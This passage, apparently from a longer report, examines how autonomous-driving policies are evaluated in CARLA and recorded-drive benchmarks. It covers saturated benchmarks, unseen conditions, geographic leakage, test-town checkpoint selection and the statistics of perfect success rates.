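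### Perfect on one test, stuck on the other

In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde first trained an image network to predict a label for each pixel, the state of traffic lights and the car's position in its lane. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one, which took the first network's features as input. The reward was highest when the car kept to the middle of the lane, pointed along it and drove at a target speed. That target fell to zero in front of a red light or an obstacle.

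In the first version of Toromanoff and colleagues' CARLA results, the policy completed between 88% and 95% of the CoRL2017 runs in Town 2. They reported results only for the training weathers, explaining that the policy had trained in all the simulator's weathers. They also warned that their training differed too much from that of other groups for a direct comparison. Another reason for caution is that, according to their appendix, the policy had trained in three towns, including Town 2, the benchmark's test town.

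The policy was also tested in two towns that were new to it, on routes with ten intersections each. It crossed 58% of the intersections in the town with European traffic lights and 36% in the one with American lights. This measure can't be compared directly with the CoRL2017 success rate, but it gives a less favourable picture of how the policy coped with new places.

After a conference accepted their paper, Toromanoff and colleagues retrained the whole system under the benchmark's rules, using only Town 1 and the four training weathers. They also adapted it to the test by widening the camera's view, cropping out the sky and removing the lane-change commands, which the two towns don't require. In their 2020 supplement, they report that the retrained policy completed 100% of runs on all four CoRL2017 tasks in new weather, in both towns.

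In the same comparison on NoCrash, the policy completed only 24% of the runs on empty roads, 34% in regular traffic and 18% in dense traffic in Town 2 in new weather. It did little better in its training town, with 36%, 34% and 26%. In most of the failed runs, the car ran out of time. The image network had learned to recognise moving obstacles in four weathers, and it mistook the sun's reflection on the wet road for a moving obstacle, so the car braked and waited.

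The success rate fell from 100% to 24% even though the roads were empty, the routes were comparably difficult and the time limit was more generous. The most obvious difference is the weather, which NoCrash changes from a cloudy noon to a sunset after rain. Chen and colleagues' retrained policy fell less in the same comparison, from 100% to 70%.

However, the change of weather doesn't fully explain the lower figure. Both tests include soft rain at sunset, which accounts for half of the runs in new weather. If the policy had completed all of these runs on NoCrash, as it did on CoRL2017, its success rate would have been at least 50%. Collisions that don't count as failures on CoRL2017 may have caused some of the additional failures, but the supplement doesn't break them down by weather.

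### Driving without a camera

Agarwal, Arora and Schneider (2021), in *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving*, reported 100% success on every CoRL2017 task in both towns. They averaged the results over three training seeds with five tests each, so the score doesn't rest on a single training run. However, for each seed they chose the version of the network that did best in validation.

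But the simulator gives their most successful policy the next positions on the route, the distance and speed of any obstacle within 15 m ahead, the state and distance of the next traffic light, and the car's offset from the ideal path. The policy also receives the car's speed, its last steering value and the distance to the goal. A network with two hidden layers turns these numbers into steering and a target speed. Because the policy has no sensor input to interpret, it is not end-to-end driving by the definition used for the other policies here.

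With these inputs, a new town also differs less from the training town. Unlike a plain turn command, the positions given to this policy describe the shape of the bend, so a left-hand bend in Town 2 produces much the same numbers as one in Town 1. Agarwal and colleagues used only the training weathers, since weather would hardly affect such a policy, and left out pedestrians because of limitations in CARLA 0.9.6.

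The researchers attribute the nearly perfect results to the simple inputs. They assume that current perception systems could supply similar data, and name camera images as the next step. A variant that had to extract the obstacles from labelled bird's-eye images completed between 95% and 100% of the runs and took about twice as long to train.

On NoCrash in dense traffic in Town 2, the policy with simulator data completed 91% of its runs, which the paper compares with 60% for the built-in autopilot. The comparison is probably unfair to the autopilot, because its figures are identical to those of Chen and colleagues, whose version of the simulator appears to have included pedestrians.

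### A test that no longer separates policies

A benchmark is saturated when good systems all score close to the maximum, as they did on CoRL2017 by 2021. The table shows results in Town 2 on the hardest CoRL2017 task and the hardest NoCrash task.

| Policy | Main input | Weather | CoRL2017, with traffic | NoCrash, Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, CARLA 0.9.5 | Camera | New | 100% | 85% |
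| Chen and colleagues, CARLA 0.9.6 | Camera | New | 100% | 39% |
| Toromanoff and colleagues, retrained | Camera | New | 100% | 18% |
| Huang and colleagues | Camera and depth | New | 94% | 43% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Simulator data | Training | 100% | 91% |

Policies with the same 100% on CoRL2017 range from 18% to 91% on NoCrash. The only policy below 100% in the CoRL2017 column did better in dense traffic than two of those that scored 100%. The CoRL2017 column offers no ranking, and a two-point gap there is one run out of 50. The last column isn't a fair ranking either, because simulator versions, pedestrians and inputs differed.

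The CoRL2017 benchmark was useful when policies still failed to turn corners in a new town. Toromanoff and colleagues already considered it much simpler than the CARLA Challenge, which began in 2019. The Challenge required policies to change lanes and recognise both European and American traffic lights on unseen maps.

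## What counts as an unseen condition?

In the papers that reported success rates of 100%, the "unseen" or "unobserved" town was Town 2. Its layout was new to most of the policies, but it had the same type of roads as the training town, and the same program controlled the other vehicles. A claim about unseen conditions is therefore incomplete unless the tester says which factors were new, and whether they were new only to the network or also to its developers, who can have compared dozens of versions in a town that was missing from the training data.

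### What can be new about a drive

The table takes nine factors and compares the training data with the CoRL2017 condition "new town and weather".

| Factor | Town 2 in new weather, compared with training |
|---|---|
| Start and goal | New |
| Map | New layout, same type of road |
| Weather and light | Two new settings, related to the trained ones |
| Appearance of objects | New buildings and textures; vehicles and pedestrians from the same library |
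| Traffic density | Depends on the policy's training data |
| Behaviour of other road users | Same control program |
| Manoeuvres required | Same: keep to the lane, turn, cross an intersection |
| Sensors | Same |
| Country and traffic rules | Same |

Few tests use a new country, even when they are designed to be far from the training data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that draw a map of the surrounding road from sensor data. Its "far extrapolation" test uses nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, divided by district. In both versions, the training data include Boston and part of Singapore, and the test data come from the rest of Singapore. The test streets are new to the network, but its training data already include left-hand traffic.

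A comparison between towns also changes several factors at once, because a new map has different routes and buildings. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoids this by using 100 pairs of routes in CARLA's Town 13. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one has a standard CARLA situation and the other changes one aspect of it, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. Any difference in score then comes from that change or from chance.

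### Samples, combinations and new kinds of situation

Test conditions also differ in how far they are from the training data. Suppose a list of factors f₁, …, fₖ describes each situation, and P gives the probability of each value, or combination of values, in the process that produces the training data.

A held-out sample comes from the same process as the training data but is not included in that data. CARLA constantly produces such samples because it randomly chooses each vehicle's color and each pedestrian's outfit, sometimes adding an umbrella, a suitcase or a guitar case. A policy may never have encountered a pedestrian in a red coat with a guitar case, but the same random process generated the pedestrians in its training data.

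In a new combination, every value occurs in training, but the values never occur together:

P(fᵢ) > 0 for every i, but P(f₁, …, fₖ) = 0.

A wet road at sunset is a new combination for a policy trained on wet roads at noon and dry roads at sunset.

A situation lies outside the training distribution if at least one of its values fᵢ never occurs in training, so that P(fᵢ) = 0. An animal on the road is an example if the training data contain no animals.

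Supervised learning assumes that test data resemble training data, which is true only of held-out samples. With a new combination of factors, success depends on whether the network has learned to handle each factor separately. Outside the training distribution, good results in training conditions are weak evidence of how the network will behave.

These categories depend on how finely the tester describes a situation. Every drive is a new combination if the list of factors is very detailed, but almost none is if the list contains only "road" and "vehicle". The network also receives pixels rather than factors, and two factors that are each familiar can together produce an image unlike any in the training data.

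### Borderline cases

Town 2 is hard to classify. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built both of the original CARLA towns from the same library of 40 buildings, 16 vehicle models and 50 pedestrian models. Since Town 2's 3D models did not appear in the training data, its buildings presumably come from a different part of the library. The two towns share the same vehicles, pedestrians, model scale and rendering software. Town 2 is therefore mostly a new arrangement of familiar parts, with some unfamiliar surfaces. Those surfaces may still matter a great deal, since slightly different textures may explain part of the higher success rate in the 2018 repeat of the test.

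Light rain is another borderline case if the training data contain only dry weather and heavy rain. This happens in CoRL2017, where, according to Xiao and colleagues, the rain in training is heavy and the rain in the sunset test is soft. Strictly, the lighter rain is outside the training distribution. But its intensity falls between two that are in the training data, and if the images change gradually as the rain gets heavier, the network has a good chance of driving well. The test weather is also a new combination, because the training data contain no rain at sunset.

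A combination of conditions can be harder than either condition alone. Policies tested on NoCrash had trained on wet roads and at sunset separately, but only a wet road at sunset produces the reflections of low sun that made Toromanoff and colleagues' car brake.

Fail2Drive includes a familiar vehicle parked at an unusual angle. The vehicle's 3D model appears in the standard CARLA training data, but never in that orientation. The situation therefore counts as unseen only if the tester records orientation as well as object type. Two of the policies that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested, HiP-AD and TransFuser++, also output the objects they detect. Both often reported the vehicle in the usual parking position, whatever its actual rotation, but sometimes still steered around it.

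Removing a familiar object can create an unseen condition. PlanT 2.0, a policy that receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, normally drove around construction sites. When the testers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign, the policy failed completely. The policy doesn't use camera images, so the new arrangement must have caused the failure, not an error in recognizing objects.

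### What the weights have already seen

A test condition that looks new sometimes overlaps with the network's training data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes leakage as a misleading relationship in the data that gives a network information during training that it would usually lack in use. It cites advice to separate training and test data by place, time and features.

Many driving datasets separate training data from test data only by time. Each drive goes into either the training set or the test set, which prevents neighbouring frames of one drive from appearing in both. But the recording cars pass through the same streets repeatedly, so training and test drives can overlap in location. NuScenes covers only about 5 km², and Argoverse 2, a dataset from six American cities, covers about 17 km². Lilja and colleagues measured how many test samples lay close to a training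 sample, then made new splits that use separate areas for training and testing. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) did the same in *Don't Test Where You Trained* for NAVSIMv1, a widely used benchmark for end-to-end driving.

| Dataset | Distance to a training sample | Test data within it, original split | Test data within it, separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 5 m | 85.5% | 1.1% |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 m | 41.9% | 0.0% |
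| NAVSIMv1 | 4 m | 89.6% | 0.2% |

The overlap had a large effect on the scores of networks that draw maps. The best camera-based network that Lilja and colleagues tested on nuScenes scored 72.7 on the original split and 26.2 on the new one, on a scale where 100 means it finds and places every map element correctly. On Argoverse 2, its score fell from 65.3 to 55.2. Networks trained on the original nuScenes split could also draw road edges that no camera showed, evidently because they had learned to recognise the place and reproduce its map.

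Drawing a map is only part of driving, so the effect on driving scores could be smaller. NAVSIMv1 contains recorded scenes from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The policy receives one moment of a recorded drive and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A short simulation then scores the path out of 100, taking into account collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort.

Poh and colleagues trained each policy twice, once on the original split and once on their geographic split, and tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on these scenes, but the one trained on the original split could have trained on other drives through the same places. They used a shared set of scenes because the two splits' own test sets differ in difficulty. Ego-MLP, which has no sensors and uses only the car's own motion, scored 2.3 points higher on the geographic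 test set than on the original one.

| Policy | Trained on original split | Trained on geographic split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.02 | 77.19 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP, no sensors | 64.34 | 62.82 | −1.5 |

Ego-MLP can't recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points indicates how much the change in training data matters apart from place recognition. Where the losses occurred is stronger evidence. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points in places where a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 m in the same direction, but only 0.7 points elsewhere, so the original split had not made it a better driver in general.

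Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, concluded instead that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's results. They trained DrivoR without any data from Pittsburgh and tested it there on NAVSIMv2, a later version of the benchmark that also uses artificially rendered views away from the recorded path. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7.

Poh and colleagues repeated this experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on recorded scenes. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities, while Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. The two groups used different policies and scenes, so both results can be correct. DrivoR is also unlikely to have improved because Pittsburgh was new to it. If chance or the changed mix of training data can shift its score by 3.7 points, the test could easily miss an effect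 as small as the 3.4 points DrivoR lost on the geographic split, although the two benchmarks calculate their scores differently. It remains unclear whether memorising places helps policies on rendered scenes.

Another experiment by Löwens and colleagues shows how useful knowledge of a place can be on NAVSIMv1. Without camera images, DrivoR scored 72.9. Adding stored image features from earlier drives near the same spot, which contained the road layout but not the current traffic, raised its score to 91.1. The version with cameras scored 93.7. A network that has memorised a street could gain a similar advantage without stored features.

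Training and test conditions also often overlap in CARLA, where many researchers now train on nearly all the public towns. Bench2Drive, a benchmark with 220 short test routes, provides training data from 12 towns and 23 kinds of weather, and most of its test routes are in those towns. Gerstenecker and colleagues add that policies usually train on the types of traffic scenario that CARLA benchmarks test. Success on such a benchmark mainly shows that a policy can handle new instances of familiar scenarios in familiar towns.

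Löwens and colleagues tested whether DrivoR's success rate depended on having trained in the test towns. They retrained DrivoR without Towns 11 and 13 and tested it only there. The success rate rose from 24.1% to 27.7%, so they found no sign of such a dependence. However, these towns account for only a quarter of the routes, and the difference amounts to about two runs, so a moderate loss could go unnoticed.

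Fail2Drive also takes place in Town 13. Two of the policies in that study had been trained on Bench2Drive data, which includes Town 13, so they were tested on new situations in a familiar town.

### What the choice of checkpoint has seen

During training, researchers save intermediate versions of a network, called checkpoints, and later choose one to test. If they use the test conditions to make this choice, information leaks into the result even though the weights have never learned from it. Huang and colleagues did this in a mild form with recordings from Town 2. Xiao and colleagues went further and let their policies drive there. They rated each checkpoint by

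V = 0.25 V_w + 0.25 V_t + 0.5 V_wt.

V_w is the success rate in Town 1 in soft rain at sunset, V_t the rate in Town 2 in clear weather, and V_wt the rate in Town 2 in soft rain at sunset. Three quarters of the rating therefore came from Town 2, the test town. They trained each type of network five times, rated five checkpoints per run and kept the best one. For their most successful combination of camera and depth images, the best checkpoint of each run was rated between 71% and 91%, with an average of 77%. The published results come from the run with 91%. Its lead was probably partly real and partly luck, and a final test in largely the same conditions can't fully separate the two.

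In *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022), Klingner, Müller and colleagues examined which validation routes predict performance in a town not used for training or selection. They trained TransFuser, a policy that uses a camera and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), in seven CARLA towns and tested it on ten long routes in Town 5. They validated it on new routes in six of the training towns. They measured the driving score, the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

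The test score never settled during training, and in one run it moved between about 5% and 35% from one checkpoint to another. The choice of checkpoint could therefore affect the score more than many changes to a network's design. The table compares ways of choosing a checkpoint over four training runs. Tiny routes contain one intersection or turn, short routes are typically 300 to 500 m long, and long routes exceed 1 km.

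| Basis for choosing the checkpoint | Driving time per checkpoint | Correlation with test score | Average test score of chosen checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint, no validation | None | – | 17.1% |
| Lowest error on recorded data | None | – | 17.5% |
| 160 tiny routes | 5 hours | −0.02 to 0.68 | 21.5% |
| 11 short routes | 2.5 hours | 0.03 to 0.76 | 22.9% |
| 22 short routes | 5 hours | 0.22 to 0.73 | 23.0% |
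| 6 long routes | 2.5 hours | −0.14 to 0.70 | 15.6% |
| 12 long routes | 5 hours | 0.06 to 0.79 | 27.1% |

Klingner and colleagues recommend many long routes for researchers with plenty of computing power and a medium-sized set of short routes for everyone else. Tiny routes were often so easy that good and bad checkpoints couldn't be told apart. With only six long routes, a single blocked car could distort the average.

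The evidence for this ranking is fairly weak. Each correlation rests on about ten checkpoints, and even if these were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level. The correlation for the 12 long routes exceeded this value in two of the four runs, and the correlation for the 22 short routes did so in three. CARLA also gives different results when the same test runs twice. The evidence is clearer that no set of validation routes in familiar towns reliably predicted the results in Town 5.

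Choosing a checkpoint by its error on recorded data was hardly better than taking the last one, so Huang and colleagues probably gained little from their recordings of Town 2. Choosing by closed-loop driving in the test town is a more serious problem, because it would let a researcher report the top of a range like the one from 5% to 35%.

### What designers and pretrained networks have seen

Test results can shape a policy that never trained in the test town, because developers learn from them. For example, if one group reports that an extra training task improves driving in Town 2, others may adopt it. A more direct example is Toromanoff and colleagues' policy, which they openly adapted to the two towns. It is hard to measure how much years of such choices have raised CoRL2017 scores, because no untouched copy of the benchmark exists for comparison.

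A test with leakage can also lead designers to the wrong conclusions. Lilja and colleagues trained a mapping network on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 points on the split with separate areas. A designer who saw only the first result would have had good reason to collect more frames of the same streets. Leakage had much less effect on the ranking of complete methods. Poh and colleagues tested four policies on NAVSIMv1 and found the same order on both splits, although DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3 points.

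Many policies also start from a network that someone else has trained on photographs, videos or text, and it is often impossible to find out exactly what that training data included. Fail2Drive's rules allow such pretraining and forbid only using the benchmark's own routes, scenarios and 3D models. Gerstenecker and colleagues consider tighter limits impractical. A policy that has never encountered a zebra in CARLA may therefore use a network trained on thousands of photographs of zebras, though probably few of these show zebras blocking traffic.

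Leakage can also occur through the stored examples that some systems look up. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) fills its initial memory with knowledge from nuScenes scenes, and three of its benchmarks also draw on nuScenes. The memory uses only training scenes and stays frozen during tests, and checkpoints are chosen on data held out from the training set. A filter also blocks entries from the scene under test, which would otherwise supply about forty nearly identical frames. But filtering by scene does not exclude other drives along the same street, which are common in nuScenes.

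### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Safety engineers divide scenarios differently, into known and unknown ones. This division comes from ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. The standard covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because the system's design or sensors are inadequate for the situation or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. For example, a car can brake sharply for a reflection on a wet road even when every component is working as its designers intended. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronic systems.

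ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them, which gives four groups. Developers can list the known hazardous scenarios, change the system or restrict where it operates, and then test each scenario on the list. They have to search for the unknown hazardous ones, for example by driving long distances on public roads or generating random situations in simulation. Each discovery moves a scenario from the unknown hazardous group to the known one. Developers aim to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

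No test can list the unknown scenarios, because listing a scenario makes it known. Nine factors with ten values each give a billion combinations, and even if a simulator could run them all, the test would leave out any factor that nobody had thought of. One Fail2Drive scenario has a wall across the road with a photograph of a road printed on it, which no combination of towns, weathers and traffic densities would have produced. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that even with their 17 new types of scenario, testing can never fully solve the problem of rare situations.

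Driving in conditions the testers have not selected can still help them estimate how often the system fails in situations they did not foresee, even if they can't predict what the next such situation will be.

A condition is "known" if the developers are aware of it and "seen" if it appears in the training data, and it can be one without the other. Developers who have read *Fail2Drive* know about vehicles parked at odd angles, but standard CARLA training data contain none. Conversely, millions of recorded frames may include a hazardous situation that no engineer has noticed. Town 2 in soft rain has been a public test since 2017, so developers know about it even if it is absent from a policy's training data. A perfect success rate there is therefore not direct evidence about unknown scenarios.

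### The case for modest claims

"New town, known scenarios" sounds less impressive than "unseen conditions", but it tells readers which conclusions the test can support. Several of the tests described so far would then look like this:

| Test | More precise description |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, static tasks | New town with familiar road types, new weather, no traffic; checkpoint chosen with recordings from the test town |
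| Chen and colleagues, CARLA 0.9.5 | New town and weather; test town not used for training or tuning |
| Xiao and colleagues | New town and weather; checkpoint chosen by driving in the test town |
| Klingner and colleagues | New town after training in seven others; checkpoint chosen in training towns |
| Gerstenecker and colleagues | New situations, each paired with a familiar one at the same place; outside pretraining allowed |

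If a paper states that only the town and weather were new, readers can see that the test provides no evidence about animals on the road or foreign traffic lights. This precision also makes results easier to compare, such as the 100% success rates that Chen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each reported in Town 2. Still, no description can name every factor, and authors need short terms for their abstracts.

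Performance in new places does not always matter. A taxi service that operates in a single district could benefit from a network that has memorized its streets, and a test on those streets would fit its operational design domain. But memorization is risky because streets change. In one scene studied by Poh and colleagues, networks trained on the original split reproduced the map labels of the place even where the camera images suggested something else. If roadworks had altered the street since the training drives, the same memorization could have produced an outdated map.

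## How much does a run without failures prove?

How much a perfect score proves depends on the number of runs, even when a paper describes its test conditions exactly. A policy that fails once in 50 episodes on average has a 60% chance of completing 25 in a row. The number of runs behind Huang and colleagues' perfect score on the static CoRL2017 tasks limits how high the true failure rate could still be.

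### The lowest success rate that fits a perfect score

If a policy completes each episode with probability p, independently of the others, it completes all n episodes with probability pⁿ. For 50 episodes, that probability is 61% if p is 99%, 8% if p is 95%, and 0.5% if p is 90%. After 50 successes in 50 runs, a tester can practically rule out a true success rate of 90%, but 95% remains possible.

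To turn this into a limit, statisticians usually discard every value of p that would give a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The lowest remaining value satisfies pⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 0.05^(1/n).

This is the exact lower bound with 95% confidence. The confidence level describes the procedure. If testers calculate such a bound after every test, the true rate will be at or above the bound in at least 95% of cases.

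A simpler version gives the highest failure rate q = 1 − p that still fits the result. For small q, the natural logarithm ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln 0.05 is about −3. The equation n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 therefore becomes q ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Episodes, all successful | Lower bound on success rate | Highest failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88.7% | 11.3% | 12% |
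| 50 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 150 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Claiming a success rate of at least 99% requires 299 runs without a failure, and claiming 99.9% requires 2,995. In a small test, one failure considerably reduces the lower bound on the success rate, from 94.2% with 50 successes in 50 runs to 90.9% with 49.

The bound is a pessimistic estimate, and the true rate may well be higher. If a tester considers all success rates equally plausible before the test, the average of the rates after n successes in n runs, weighted by their probability, is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 98.1% for 50 runs.

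### Twenty-five episodes or fifty

For CoRL2017, it isn't certain which row of the table applies, because sources differ on whether each task has 25 or 50 episodes in the two test weathers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' published results mostly fit 50. In the test weathers, every success rate of their two learned policies is an even percentage, as it must be with 50 episodes. However, their modular system has rates of 95%, 89% and 47% there, which neither 25 nor 50 episodes can produce.

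If a policy succeeds in every episode, the highest failure rate that fits the data is about one in nine for 25 episodes and one in 17 for 50. The calculations below assume 50 episodes, which is the more likely number.

Pooling the 150 runs of Huang and colleagues' policy on the three static tasks gives a lower bound of 98.0% on the average success rate across the tasks. This bound holds even though the tasks differ in difficulty, because unequal success rates make a perfect score less likely than equal rates with the same average. It doesn't hold for the hardest task alone, where only that task's 50 runs count.

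### From episodes to kilometres

At the average route lengths in Town 2, 50 episodes each of Straight, One turn and Navigation add up to

50 × (100 m + 170 m + 360 m) = 31.5 km.

If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre, the probability that a policy drives D kilometres without one is e^(−λD). Setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/D, the rule of three for distances. A perfect score over 31.5 km therefore can't exclude, at 95% confidence, a rate of one failure every 10.5 km. With only 25 episodes per task, it couldn't exclude one every 5.3 km.

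A policy that fails once every 10.5 km has a 5% chance of a perfect score on all three static tasks, but it would complete only 39% of ten-kilometre drives. CoRL2017's rule for what counts as a failure is lenient, so collisions could be more frequent than failures.

### Longer routes have lower success rates

If a policy fails at a constant rate per metre, doubling the length of a route squares the probability of completing it. A policy that completes 90% of 300 m routes would complete 81% of 600 m routes without driving any worse.

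*Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving* (Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette, 2021) measures the success of one system at five distances. (This is a different group from Agarwal, Arora and Schneider, who drove CARLA with simulator data.) The system receives a top-down map of the surrounding roads and drives in CARLA without other road users. In training, its only reward was 1 for reaching the goal. The goal started one metre away, and the distance grew by a metre after each success and shrank by a metre after each failure. Training ended at 100 m.

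The researchers trained the network that condenses the map and the networks that drive at the same time in one version of the system, and one after the other in a second version. The table gives success rates for 100 runs on stretches of road that were not used in training. The predictions assume a constant failure rate, calculated from the result at 100 m.

| Distance to goal | Trained together, measured | Predicted | Trained in sequence, measured | Predicted |
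|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 100% | 96% | 91% | 98% |
| 50 m | 85% | 91% | 90% | 95% |
| 100 m | 82% | – | 90% | – |
| 200 m | 66% | 67% | 69% | 81% |
| 300 m | 41% | 55% | 51% | 73% |

The first version succeeded in all 100 of its 20 m runs but failed in more than half of its 300 m runs. The 20 m runs covered only 2 km in total, so they could not rule out a failure rate of one every 670 m. In the runs over 100 m, this version failed about once every 500 m.

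The constant-rate prediction is accurate for the first version at 200 m but too optimistic at 300 m, and too optimistic for the second version at both distances. With 100 runs, chance could explain the first version's 14-point gap at 300 m, since the prediction itself rests on an uncertain result, but it is a less convincing explanation for the second version's 22-point gap. The system may drive worse on long routes because the goal is an input to its driving networks and was never more than 100 m away in training. For such a system, even a correct conversion from episodes to kilometres overstates how well it will do on longer drives.

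Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette also published a video in which the car drives about 1.2 km. If the failure rate is constant and matches the first version's result at 100 m, about 9% of attempts would get that far. A system that usually fails over this distance could therefore still produce one successful drive.

Route length also affects comparisons between CARLA's two towns. In the first CoRL2017 results, the imitation policy's success rate on Navigation fell from 86% over 770 m in the training town to 40% over only 360 m in the new town. If failures occur at a constant rate per kilometre, that corresponds to one failure every 5.1 km in the training town and one every 390 m in the new town, or about 13 times as many failures per kilometre.

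### Why repeated routes are not independent

All these bounds assume independent episodes. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume, for tests of robot policies, that the starting situation in each trial comes from the same distribution and does not depend on the other trials. But CoRL2017 repeats the same 25 routes per task in every weather, and NoCrash also repeats its routes at every traffic density.

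Driving 31.5 km in Town 2 covers more than 20 times the length of its 1.4 km road network. If each of its eight intersections has three arms, a car can cross them in only 48 ways. A policy that can't handle one particular bend may fail on every route that includes it, in both weather conditions. Once a policy has driven a bend successfully, it will probably do so again, so the second success adds little information.

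Repeated tests by Xiao and colleagues show how strongly the route can determine the outcome. They ran the whole benchmark three times with the same trained networks. One network processed camera and depth images separately and combined them near the output. In the new town, it completed an average of 77%, 59%, 52% and 56% of the runs on the four tasks. With 100 independent runs per test and the same chance of success on every route, the standard deviation between tests should be four to five percentage points at these averages. The measured standard deviations were 0.0, 2.1, 0.6 and 2.3 points. The most likely explanation is that the car succeeded and failed on mostly the same routes each time.

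A small standard deviation over repeated tests can therefore make a success rate look more precise than it is. In the new town and weather, the best network of Xiao and colleagues completed 94.00 ± 0.00% of its runs with traffic, or 47 of 50 in each of three tests. The ± 0.00 means only that repeating the same test gave the same total. If the 50 runs were a random sample of possible drives, a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the success rate would extend from 83% to 99%.

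Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with an effective sample size,

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of runs, m the number of runs per route and ρ the correlation between outcomes on the same route. With 50 runs, two per route and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 33, and the lower bound for a perfect score drops from 94% to about 91%. If the two weathers always produce the same outcome, the effective number is 25. A tester can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, because all the outcomes are the same. The formula also ignores the overlap between routes that share a street.

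How much the repetition matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the policy can drive these 25 routes in these two weather conditions, 50 successful runs support it almost directly. For a claim about other routes in Town 2, the number of different routes matters more than the number of runs. For a claim about new towns in general, the sample is one town, however many runs are made there.

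### Is 100% better than 92%?

On the Navigation task in the new town and weather, Huang and colleagues' policy succeeded in 100% of runs, and CILRS, the best policy in the NoCrash paper, succeeded in 92%. If each figure comes from 50 runs, that is 50 successes against 46.

Fisher's exact test starts from the assumption that the two policies are equally good, so that the four failures among the 100 runs could have fallen on either of them. The probability that all four fall on CILRS is

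(50 · 49 · 48 · 47) / (100 · 99 · 98 · 97) = 0.059.

A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme opposite result, in which the other policy has all four failures. This doubles the p-value to about 0.12, so the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. CILRS would have needed six failures, or a success rate of 88%, for the difference to be significant.

Fisher's test treats the two sets of runs as separate samples, although both policies drove the same list of routes. A paired test compares them route by route and counts only the routes on which exactly one policy succeeded. There are four such routes, and the same policy succeeded on all of them. If either policy were equally likely to be the one that succeeded on each of these routes, the probability of a result at least this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so the conclusion is the same.

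A difference that isn't significant can still be real. Pooling the three static tasks gives 150 successes against 140, with a p-value of about 0.002. This is much better evidence than Navigation alone that Huang and colleagues' policy improved on CILRS, although the overlap between routes makes the true p-value larger. The tests with traffic also provide stronger evidence. In regular traffic on NoCrash, the policies completed 82% and 56% of their runs, which would give a p-value of about 0.01 with 50 independent runs each.

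Detecting small differences between success rates near 100% requires far larger tests. A tester needs about 550 independent runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 92% and 96%. The CoRL2017 condition with a new town and new weather has 50 runs per task.

### Tests that can stop early

Researchers who get a p-value of 0.12 may run another 50 episodes and test again. If they claim success as soon as a p-value falls below 0.05, the risk of a false claim exceeds 5%, because each extra test is another chance to get a low p-value by luck. The risk is about 8% with two equally spaced tests and about 14% with five. Snyder and colleagues describe this as inadvertent p-hacking. Testers can avoid it by fixing the number of runs in advance, as a conventional test requires, but they then have to guess how many will be enough.

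Robotics researchers face the same problem with physical robots, where a person has to reset the scene after each trial and comparisons often rest on only 10 to 60 trials. Snyder and colleagues' test, STEP, lets the tester check the results after every pair of trials and decide that the new policy is better, that the old one is at least as good, or that testing should continue. The tester sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false claim beforehand, and the decision rules spread that risk over all the checks. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

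In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded a towel. A policy with little training succeeded in 56% of 50 trials, and a version with more training succeeded in 92%. STEP detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials of each policy, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. In another experiment, a robot running a single policy had to clean up a spill. It succeeded in 80% of trials with the kind of towel and mug used in training, but in only 28% with unfamiliar ones. STEP needed 8 to 13 trials per condition to detect that difference.

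Smaller effects were much harder to confirm. When a robot had to place a carrot on a plate, its success rate fell from 68% to 59% as distracting objects became more common, but STEP reached no decision with 100 trials under each condition. The researchers estimate that a reliable comparison would take about 500 trials per condition if these were the true success rates. A nine-point drop in a new town could also go undetected in a driving test with 50 episodes.

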